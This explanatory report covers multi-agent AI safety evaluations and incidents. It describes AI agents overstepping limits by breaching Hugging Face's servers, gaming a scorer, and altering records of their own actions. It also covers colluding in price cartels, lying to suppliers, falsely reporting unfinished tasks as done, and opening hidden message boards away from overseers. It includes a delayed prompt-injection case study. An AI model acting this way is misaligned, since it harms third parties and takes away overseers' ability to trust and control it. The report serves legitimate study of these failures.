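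Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation that began as a test of single agents. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent receives $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

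The score is the agent's final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent can keep notes and set reminders. The test measures persistence more directly than METR's time horizon does, because a bad order in March can still leave the machine empty in April.

In the original version of the test, from early 2025, every model broke down in some runs. An agent might misread a delivery date, try to stock goods that had not arrived, and then treat the empty storeroom as a crisis. One agent decided that the business had closed, kept being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Agents rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

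Later failures were less dramatic. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before agreeing what it was buying, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each and energy drinks for $6. Andon Labs reports that the best agents now use their tools at a steady rate all year and do not get worse over time. They owe much of their lead to finding goods at low prices.

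Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results up to 24 September. The company ran each of the three new models alone six times, then had them compete with one another in four games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | not in these games |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | not in these games |
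| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The progress is real, since Grok 4.3 had ended its year with an average of $35. But the exact ranking means little where scores are close. The leaderboard puts Opus 5 only $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, and their scores have margins of plus or minus $2,094 and $1,181 respectively. Models also still have plenty of room to improve, as Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times what Astra made.

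### Cartels and a one-cent betrayal

The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score. Competition lowered the average takings of the three new models by 27% for GPT-6 Sol, 25% for Grok 4.7 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Agents can avoid some of that loss by agreeing not to compete on price.

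In July 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 together. Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew they were writing to other AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The agents bought the bottles for $1.50 each. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's sales of water fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

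A simplified calculation shows why the agents had an incentive both to make the agreement and to break it. Suppose tourists buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. With all three machines at $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. An agent that alone drops to $2.14 sells all 90 and makes 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. If the others match it the next day, each makes $19.20. The agent that broke the agreement has gained $38.10 once and then loses 30 cents a day compared with keeping it, so it stays ahead for 127 days. However, if the agents kept undercutting one another down to $1.51, each would make only 30 cents a day.

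The agents began by colluding against the customers, but within a day they were in conflict with each other. Conflict seems to have been common in these games. Opus broke 11 agreements with its competitors, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus also started a wholesale business, offered its rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

In an earlier Andon Labs test, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, though less than earlier models, and also earned less. Andon Labs' next comparison, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, describes Claude Fable 5 as the only model to start price collusion in games with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other, internal business simulations, Fable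 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, a figure that NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* also gives.

| Model | Test | Reported price coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Arena | Organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal simulations | Cartels in 4 of 12 runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Internal simulations | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs |
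| Claude Opus 5 | Arena, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | Proposed or joined cartels in 6 of 6 games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Arena, with GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | No collusion in 4 games |

With so few runs, some of these differences could be chance. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least as large as 9 against 4 would appear about one time in ten. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is much harder to attribute to chance, because a gap as large as six out of six against none out of four would appear only about once in 200 times if the two models had the same tendency.

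But the two models also faced different rivals. Opus 5 played against Sol, which proposed the first cartel, while neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded, and an agent can't form a cartel without a willing partner.

Andon Labs also read the model's reasoning. The September post reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. This is better evidence of restraint than the absence of a cartel, since a model might not form one simply because it hadn't noticed the option.

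The restraint did not extend to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number deliberately. This caution is warranted because models often misremember prices. By the same standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

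One possible explanation is that Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 specifically against price-fixing. The wide coverage of Andon Labs' earlier results gave it good reason to. Such training would be worthwhile, but it would make the same test a poor guide to how the model behaves when it can collude in other ways.

### Did the test invite collusion?

The tests strongly encouraged the agents to chase profit. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell each agent that it will be judged solely on its "bank account balance". In at least one case, the instructions for the competitive version also included a threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents. *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises the company's work for Anthropic, quotes these instructions, which were given to Claude Mythos Preview. In the July games, the simulated management accepted complaints about cheating but never acted on them,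 so agents that formed a cartel risked no fine.

These games measure what a model does when it has a profit target, a way to contact its rivals and no law enforcement. The result is narrow but useful, because a careless company might well put an agent in that position. It doesn't show that Opus 5 generally tends to collude, since the instructions and payoffs strongly encouraged collusion. But nobody told the agents to fix prices, so the games measure more than capability.

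Comparing models provides better evidence about propensity than any single result does. If two models have the same instructions and payoffs, and only one forms cartels, the instructions can't explain the difference. Opus 5.5, which had the same basic aim as Opus 5, declined to collude, so the pressure in the test was not enough to make every capable model collude.

Andon Labs' researchers accept part of the criticism. According to Inc. Russia, they acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the test offers individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing models' trustworthiness. Co-founder Lukas Petersson doesn't think this makes the results safe to ignore. He argues that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

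His point is a good reason to keep investigating, and AISI's July test, in which an agent deceived a real maintainer during an exercise, supports it. But it doesn't settle whether the cartels show how models would behave outside the simulation. A model that treats Vending-Bench as a game may act differently elsewhere, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be scrupulous at work. Researchers would have to vary the game to find out.

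A control condition is a version of an experiment that leaves out the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. For Vending-Bench Arena, one control would replace the profit-only instruction with an ordinary one, such as "run the business well and obey the law." If the cartels disappeared, the original wording probably caused them. Another control would keep the original wording but have the management fine any agent caught fixing prices, to test whether agents avoid collusion only when it costs them money.

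A third control would close the email channel. Prices might still stay high, because agents can learn to match one another's prices without communicating. Evaluators would also have to confirm that the agents could not exchange messages some other way, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 on a board that nobody had approved. Evaluators could also replace the rivals with a simple program that proposes a cartel on a fixed day. Every model would then face the same offer, and evaluators could distinguish models that start cartels from those that only join them.

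Such experiments need far more runs than Andon Labs has published. To have a four in five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 75% and 33%, an evaluator would need about 20 runs of each version. Detecting a difference between 50% and 33% would take more than 130 runs of each. A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $476 with Opus 5.5, so 130 runs of a single agent would cost about $62,000, excluding the cost of running its rivals. With GPT-6 Sol, a year costs $104, and the same number of runs would cost about $13,500.

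### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Vending-Bench uses programs to stand in for suppliers and customers, but in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) the agents dealt with real people. The agents ran in a live laboratory and had memory that lasted between sessions, email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. They could also use a shell, a text interface through which a program can run almost any command on a computer. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some as ordinary users and some as attackers.

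The study was a red-teaming exercise, so it has no score. It reports eleven case studies, which the team chose as representative, and some failed attempts. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some used computing resources without limit, made a service unavailable or accepted a false identity. In some cases an outsider gained partial control of the system. Agents also passed unsafe practices on to one another.

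In one case, several of these failures followed from a single mistake. A researcher persuaded an agent they did not own to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server it managed. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added invented holidays with instructions for observing them. The agent read the new text and followed it. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the document with another agent.

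This happened because the agent treated a document that someone else controlled as part of its own rules. It is a delayed form of prompt injection, in which malicious instructions appear in the source only after the agent has accepted it. Someone who checked the document on the first day would have found nothing wrong. The 2026 contest had left out such delayed attacks.

In this case, one agent had a bad source and recommended it to another. This does not fit neatly into Hammond and colleagues' three types of failure, which are miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The agents were not pursuing a shared goal badly, fighting over different goals or conspiring against anyone. Two of the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list alongside the three types, network effects and multi-agent security, describe the case better. An evaluator who looked only for the three types might not have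 tested for it.

In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. Such reports cause more trouble in a group of agents, because another agent may accept the report and build its own work on it, where a person could check the computer.

### What eleven cases can support

The study gives no failure rate, and readers can't calculate one because it doesn't report how many attempts the researchers made. If all twenty had made ten attempts a day for two weeks, eleven failures in 2,800 attempts would be a rate of 0.4%. If the group had made only 50 serious attempts, the rate would be 22%. The eleven cases are also not a full count of failures, because the team selected them.

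Shapira and colleagues call their study exploratory and a first contribution. They say that their findings "establish the existence" of vulnerabilities in realistic settings, but they do not claim to show how often these occur. The evidence fully supports the claim that the vulnerabilities exist. If a company maintains that its agents would never take orders from a stranger, one clear case of a similar agent doing so is enough reason to check. The reported failures are also easier to take seriously than those in a simulation, since the agents had working email accounts and a real shell.

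The case studies are weaker evidence about what the group contributed. Several of the failures, such as obeying a stranger or revealing private information, need only one agent. A controlled version of the constitution case could test an agent with and without lasting memory, both alone and among other agents. The researchers would send the same edited document to the agent in each of these four set-ups, say twenty times. If a lone agent with memory followed the hostile instructions as often as an agent in a group, the group would have spread the failure but not caused it.

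This would take 80 runs, and the researchers could no longer change their approach whenever an agent did something surprising. It makes more sense to do the exploratory study first and then run controlled experiments on the failures that look most dangerous.

### Agents that change as they work

The agent in the constitution case changed its behaviour because an attacker edited its rules. An agent may also change without an attacker, through what it learns from its own work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem, which they call "misevolution", at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their 15 February report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. It examines two ways misevolution can happen.

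The first is through memory. Suppose a customer service agent saves a record of each conversation with the customer's rating. When a new customer writes, the agent looks up similar conversations and copies the responses that earned the best ratings. Customers who receive refunds tend to give five stars, so after a few hundred conversations the agent may offer a refund to someone who only asked when a parcel would arrive. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The model has not changed, and a test on the agent's first day, when its memory was empty, would not have revealed the problem.

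The second way is through tools that an agent writes or finds and then keeps. An agent might write a short program that packs up a folder of press photographs and uploads it to a public link, which is harmless. A month later, it uses the same program to send customer records to a colleague and makes them public. A tool from a stranger may also contain hostile code, and an agent that saves the tool will run that code each time it uses it. If several agents share a collection of tools, one agent's bad choice of tool affects them all.

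Liu and colleagues found that reward hacking and the reuse of unsafe tools both remained too common to ignore. They also tried adding explicit safety reminders and rules to the prompt, but concluded that these gave only superficial protection. One plausible reason is that a reminder is a single general sentence, while the agent's memory contains many specific examples of the shortcut working. A developer who tests a new agent and then lets it collect memories for six months therefore needs to test it again with those memories in place.

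### Contact with other agents on Moltbook

The Shanghai team also tested whether agents pick up bad behaviour from what other agents write. It monitored the safety of OpenClaw agents as they took part in Moltbook, a social network launched in late January 2026 on which AI agents post and reply to each other. Many agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that AISI later used in its sandbox experiment.

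Liu and colleagues conclude that interaction on Moltbook "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". Their caution is warranted, because a test that finds no change may have missed a small one. Suppose an agent refuses 90% of harmful requests before joining the network and 85% afterwards. A test with 200 requests before and 200 after would miss that drop about two times in three.

The agents also spent less than three weeks on the network, because it launched less than three weeks before the date of the report. An agent that reads posts for a year might change more. The result also depends on what other agents posted in those weeks. If they posted mostly idle chat, the test shows only that idle chat does little harm.

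The same report also gives a reason to expect more trouble when someone is trying to cause it. The team had models try to change other models' opinions in conversation, and found that recent reasoning models were much better at this than earlier ones. A training method designed to make models harder to persuade reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62%.

This also explains how the Moltbook result can be consistent with *Agents of Chaos*. Agents on Moltbook came across whatever others had written, whereas in the laboratory a person chose one agent, gained its trust and wrote instructions for it. The Moltbook result is somewhat reassuring for a company that lets its agents read a social network, but the company should still expect attackers to use the network to give agents instructions, as the researcher did with the constitution.

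A stronger version of the Moltbook test would compare three groups of identical agents. The first would read Moltbook, the second would read the same amount of ordinary human writing, and the third would read Moltbook posts with some harmful advice added. The second group would show whether any change came from other agents' posts or simply from having more text in memory, and the third would show whether the test can detect harm. If the planted advice made agents less safe and ordinary posts did not, the finding would be much more convincing. If neither had any effect, the agents might be robust or the test might miss real changes in safety, and the team would need a more sensitive test to find out which.

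## The Hugging Face incident: coordination that no test was looking for

In the live laboratory and on Moltbook, people had deliberately put agents in contact. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents' hacking skills and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test scored each agent on whether it could exploit a software flaw and did not measure contact between agents. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

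### A benchmark with impossible tasks

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes the benchmark OpenAI was using. Its 898 tasks come from real security flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, perhaps by making the program crash. It must turn that input into a working attack that runs code without permission, then submit a "flag" as proof, as in a capture-the-flag challenge.

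In the published results, a captured flag counts as a success only if a model judge reads the transcript and confirms that the agent used the flaw named in the task. This check reduced GPT-5.5's count from 210 flags to 120 and Claude Mythos Preview's from 226 to 157. The judge was far more reliable than the judges in the joint exercise on fraud, since one version agreed with human experts on all 58 transcripts in a trial.

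Wang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes decided the assigned flaw was useless and looked for entirely different ways to break in. They correctly reported this as a sign of capability. It was also early evidence about propensity, because it showed what agents tend to do when the permitted approach seems unworkable. The habit did no harm within the benchmark's containers.

Some tasks could not be solved by any permitted method. Many software flaws can't be turned into an attack, and the benchmark's makers did not have a worked solution for every task. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), cites the benchmark makers' estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible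 to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI ran the benchmark without the judge, so an agent could pass a task that was impossible to solve in the intended way by exploiting a different flaw.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI gave each agent its own container with no direct internet access, but the agents all installed software packages through the same internal service, which did not hide one user's activity from another. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, as AISI did in its own test later that month. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can use. Others, including about 95% of those involved in the attack, ran on an internal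 research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible noticed traces of other agents in the shared service and left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a judge would read their transcripts and disqualify any improperly obtained flag. OpenAI wasn't running this check, but hundreds of agents tried to fool it because they believed it was in place.

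On 9 July, the agent that had posted the first message passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator, splitting the research into several projects and sending out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

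The agents also developed rules for working together. Shared work had an "owner", and any agent could call for a "hold" or a "veto" on a risky step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the rest. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might end their runs, so that others could learn from the outcome. An agent working alone could not use the result of an experiment that ended its run. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They also acknowledge that the group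 had not achieved its main aim of reliably fooling the scorer by 13 July, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

The attack grew out of this research. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents obtained private data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part, and about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

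Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, eleven days after the first message on the main board, an alert at OpenAI led its staff to discover the company's connection to the breach the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

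### What the agents were after

After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, in late July, that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to ExploitGym. But many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of limited use to them.

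The evidence for this conclusion includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or the records of other attempts, so at least 86 mentioned both. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These figures modestly support the conclusion that the agents were mostly interested in the scorer rather than the answers. However, a language model assigned the labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

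A stolen answer invalidates one test result, but a way to fool the scorer could invalidate all of them. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had altered the record of their own actions. As far as the investigators could tell, these alterations were all small-scale trials. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about deceiving the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive people at OpenAI, though they relied on AI searches that could have missed stronger ones.

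Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then carried on. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have been social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Two weeks later, one of AISI's agents showed less restraint and pressured a real software maintainer.

No agent told a human. The investigators' search found between three and six agents that considered it, and they dropped the idea because reporting wasn't their task or because they saw no way to do it. OpenAI could test how much the lack of a way to report mattered by giving agents an obvious one and counting how many used it. If hardly any did, that lack could not explain why no agent told a human in July.

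### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They published their report on 26 August. How much they found depended heavily on the amount of data they had.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 after allowing for overlap. The investigators did not learn until then that agents had successfully altered some of their records, so a report based on the two days originally planned would have missed this.

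They also tested whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent behind each one. They traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six more to a likely agent, but could not trace the last one. This is good evidence that few important participants were missing, although many transcripts had small gaps.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts in full, because a single one often ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, and they made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis also failed to make clear that one of the agents being studied had acted deceptively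 when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them, though they did not catch it lying. The broad story also rests on messages, access records and Hugging Face's own account, so it doesn't depend on trusting the model. The finer judgements, such as which motive came first or how often agents thought about deceiving people, depend on that trust much more. Repeating a sample of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, because unrelated models are less likely to share blind spots.

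### Who set the terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and whether the company had responded properly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of its scope and terms.

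This arrangement is open to objection because the company under examination chose the period, supplied the data and could delete what it did not want published. The excluded subjects are also the ones where an outside verdict might have embarrassed it most. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters were still undisclosed after both reports came out.

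The investigators write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it means they were under real pressure to be gentle.

METR and Redwood Research say they stand by their substantive findings, and they took no payment apart from the computing credit. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in their private version, but they paraphrased others. They also praise OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still going on.

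This is a reasonable defence of the facts in the report, several of which are plainly unflattering to OpenAI, but a weaker defence of what the report leaves out. METR had previously proposed how outsiders should investigate an agent's propensities after such an incident. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble questions in that proposal, and OpenAI added the one about the benchmark. Three of the proposal's subjects were missing: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had developed in training and could be corrected.

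Without answers to those questions about root causes, an investigation can establish what the agents did in July, but it offers little evidence of whether the next model will do the same. OpenAI addressed some of the questions in its report, but Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' behaviour, but only OpenAI's account of its causes.

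A fuller investigation would need training records as well as transcripts, and investigators would have to choose their own samples and run new experiments on the model. They could not run experiments here because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. This was a sensible safety measure, but it also removed the best evidence of what the model would do in other conditions. A secure copy for investigators would have kept the model contained while still allowing experiments. If companies agreed to these terms of access before any incident, investigators would not have to negotiate with a company whose goodwill they need. Regulators may be better placed to insist on such terms because they can demand some records by law.

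### OpenAI's account, and the warnings since May

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It matches the outside investigation's account of the main events and adds that similar behaviour had begun two months earlier in training.

On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could not reach. It tried and failed to get to the internet by breaking through the package service. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that was also out of reach. It left a note in the service for any other agent that might have the file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

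On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, replaced it and fixed the known weakness, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents started a new message board within about a day. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them.

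OpenAI had therefore seen the behaviour more than once before the attack. Its staff treated it mainly as a fault in the package service and repaired the fault they knew about. But the agents still tended to look for one another, and they found another weakness to use. A security team can usually fix a weakness and move on, but an evaluator who finds an agent looking for weaknesses also needs to ask why it is doing so and whether it will look for others after the fix.

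The training runs partly explain the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from runs that contributed to the research model and found that cheating and probing the surrounding computer systems had both become more common as training went on. Some of these actions had earned rewards, which would have made the model more likely to repeat them. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they should not have shared, also rose sharply, but monitoring only the overall rate of such communication would not have revealed this because that rate stayed roughly flat.

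The two reports differ on some points. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, while the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, emphasise the scorer. OpenAI also says that no attempt to alter the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two groups may have been looking at different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. It matters because every investigation of this kind depends on accurate records.

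### Rare behaviour in a large group

An ordinary test could easily have missed this behaviour. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 finds a way to communicate when it runs out of legitimate options. We can use the formula for repeated attacks, with agents in place of attempts, to calculate the chance that at least one agent does this. For 100 isolated runs, the chance is about 10%, so about nine in ten evaluations of that size would not detect the behaviour. For 1,200 parallel runs, it is about 70%.

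| Agents that find a channel | 100 runs | 1,200 runs | 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 11% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 18% |

These rates are invented, and the runs in July were not independent. Many agents were copies of the same model working on the same impossible task, so they were likely to have the same idea. Agents had set up another, less popular board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. This suggests that finding a channel was more likely than in the lowest row of the table.

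Besides the number of runs, it matters whether the agents can communicate. If one of 1,200 agents tries to make contact over a shared channel, the other 1,199 can learn of it from a single message, whereas if the agents were truly isolated, only one run would have gone wrong. In July, discovery of the board may have been rare, but more than 90% of the agents already active on it took part in the attack. That figure is weaker evidence about agents in general, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board. Multiplying the misbehaviour rate of a lone agent by the number of agents would have given a risk estimate that was far too low.

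Isolated tests may also miss the behaviour because an agent can't answer a message that nobody has sent. Evaluators could plant a message from an imaginary fellow agent in each test environment and count how many agents reply, share information or follow instructions. If most of them do, a hundred runs would be more than enough to show it. Evaluators would still need very large tests to estimate how often an agent starts a channel by itself, but they would know how fast the behaviour could spread once one did.

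The agents' written reasoning was explicit about the board, the cheating and the attack, so detecting the incident would not have required much insight into their hidden intentions. OpenAI now plans more automated monitoring of such reasoning, which would probably have caught the incident within hours. This monitoring will work only as long as agents continue to write down what they are doing.

### A wider warning, or a freak event?

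The evidence Cotra and her co-investigators collected makes the incident look like a warning of wider danger. Hundreds of agents recognised that they were going beyond their instructions and continued anyway. Without being asked, they divided the work, recruited one another and gave up their own test scores for the group, and none alerted a person. More capable agents, or agents with a target that mattered more than a benchmark score, might do much more damage in the same way.

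OpenAI instead attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. There is good evidence that each mattered. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also stresses that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

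The company's best evidence is a later experiment, which showed that the tendency to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the scaffold and instructions the company uses in its products. That makes a repeat by customers' agents much less likely. But the result is preliminary, and even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If one agent in ten would otherwise misbehave, one in 1,000 still would, and the table gives a 70% chance of at least one among 1,200.

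Each of the conditions also looks less unusual on its own. Most large benchmarks contain broken tasks, developers deliberately train agents to persist, and agents commonly share services for storing files or installing software. The May episodes involved a spreadsheet and a protein database, so agents can start looking for a way out and for one another without a hacking benchmark or an instruction to attack anything. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have reportedly set up improvised message boards too.

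A small number of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part, as well as those running on the research model. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. This happened after the period that the outside investigators had examined.

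The scale of the July attack probably depended on an unusual combination of conditions. The underlying behaviour seems more general, and the best evidence for that is OpenAI's own history from May. It is harder to judge whether the incident is evidence of something worse. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a few held back from going further. One obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's running servers and apparently did neither, and another vetoed the plan to email a dataset's owner. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigation did not examine whether the same agents would have held back with more at stake.

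## How developers decide: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than eight weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer has to weigh test scores, incident reports and staff opinions to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and each company wrote its own rules.

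The process starts with a named threat, such as criminals using a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer sets a capability threshold, here the level of hacking skill at which such an attack would become much easier, and tests whether the model has reached it. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters or limits on who may use the model, and gathers evidence that they work. Then someone with authority approves the release.

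A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released if its safeguards are good enough, though this is usually harder to test than the capability. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation after a report on the safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises that report for the public but leaves out details that could help attackers.

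### Did Astra reach the Critical threshold?

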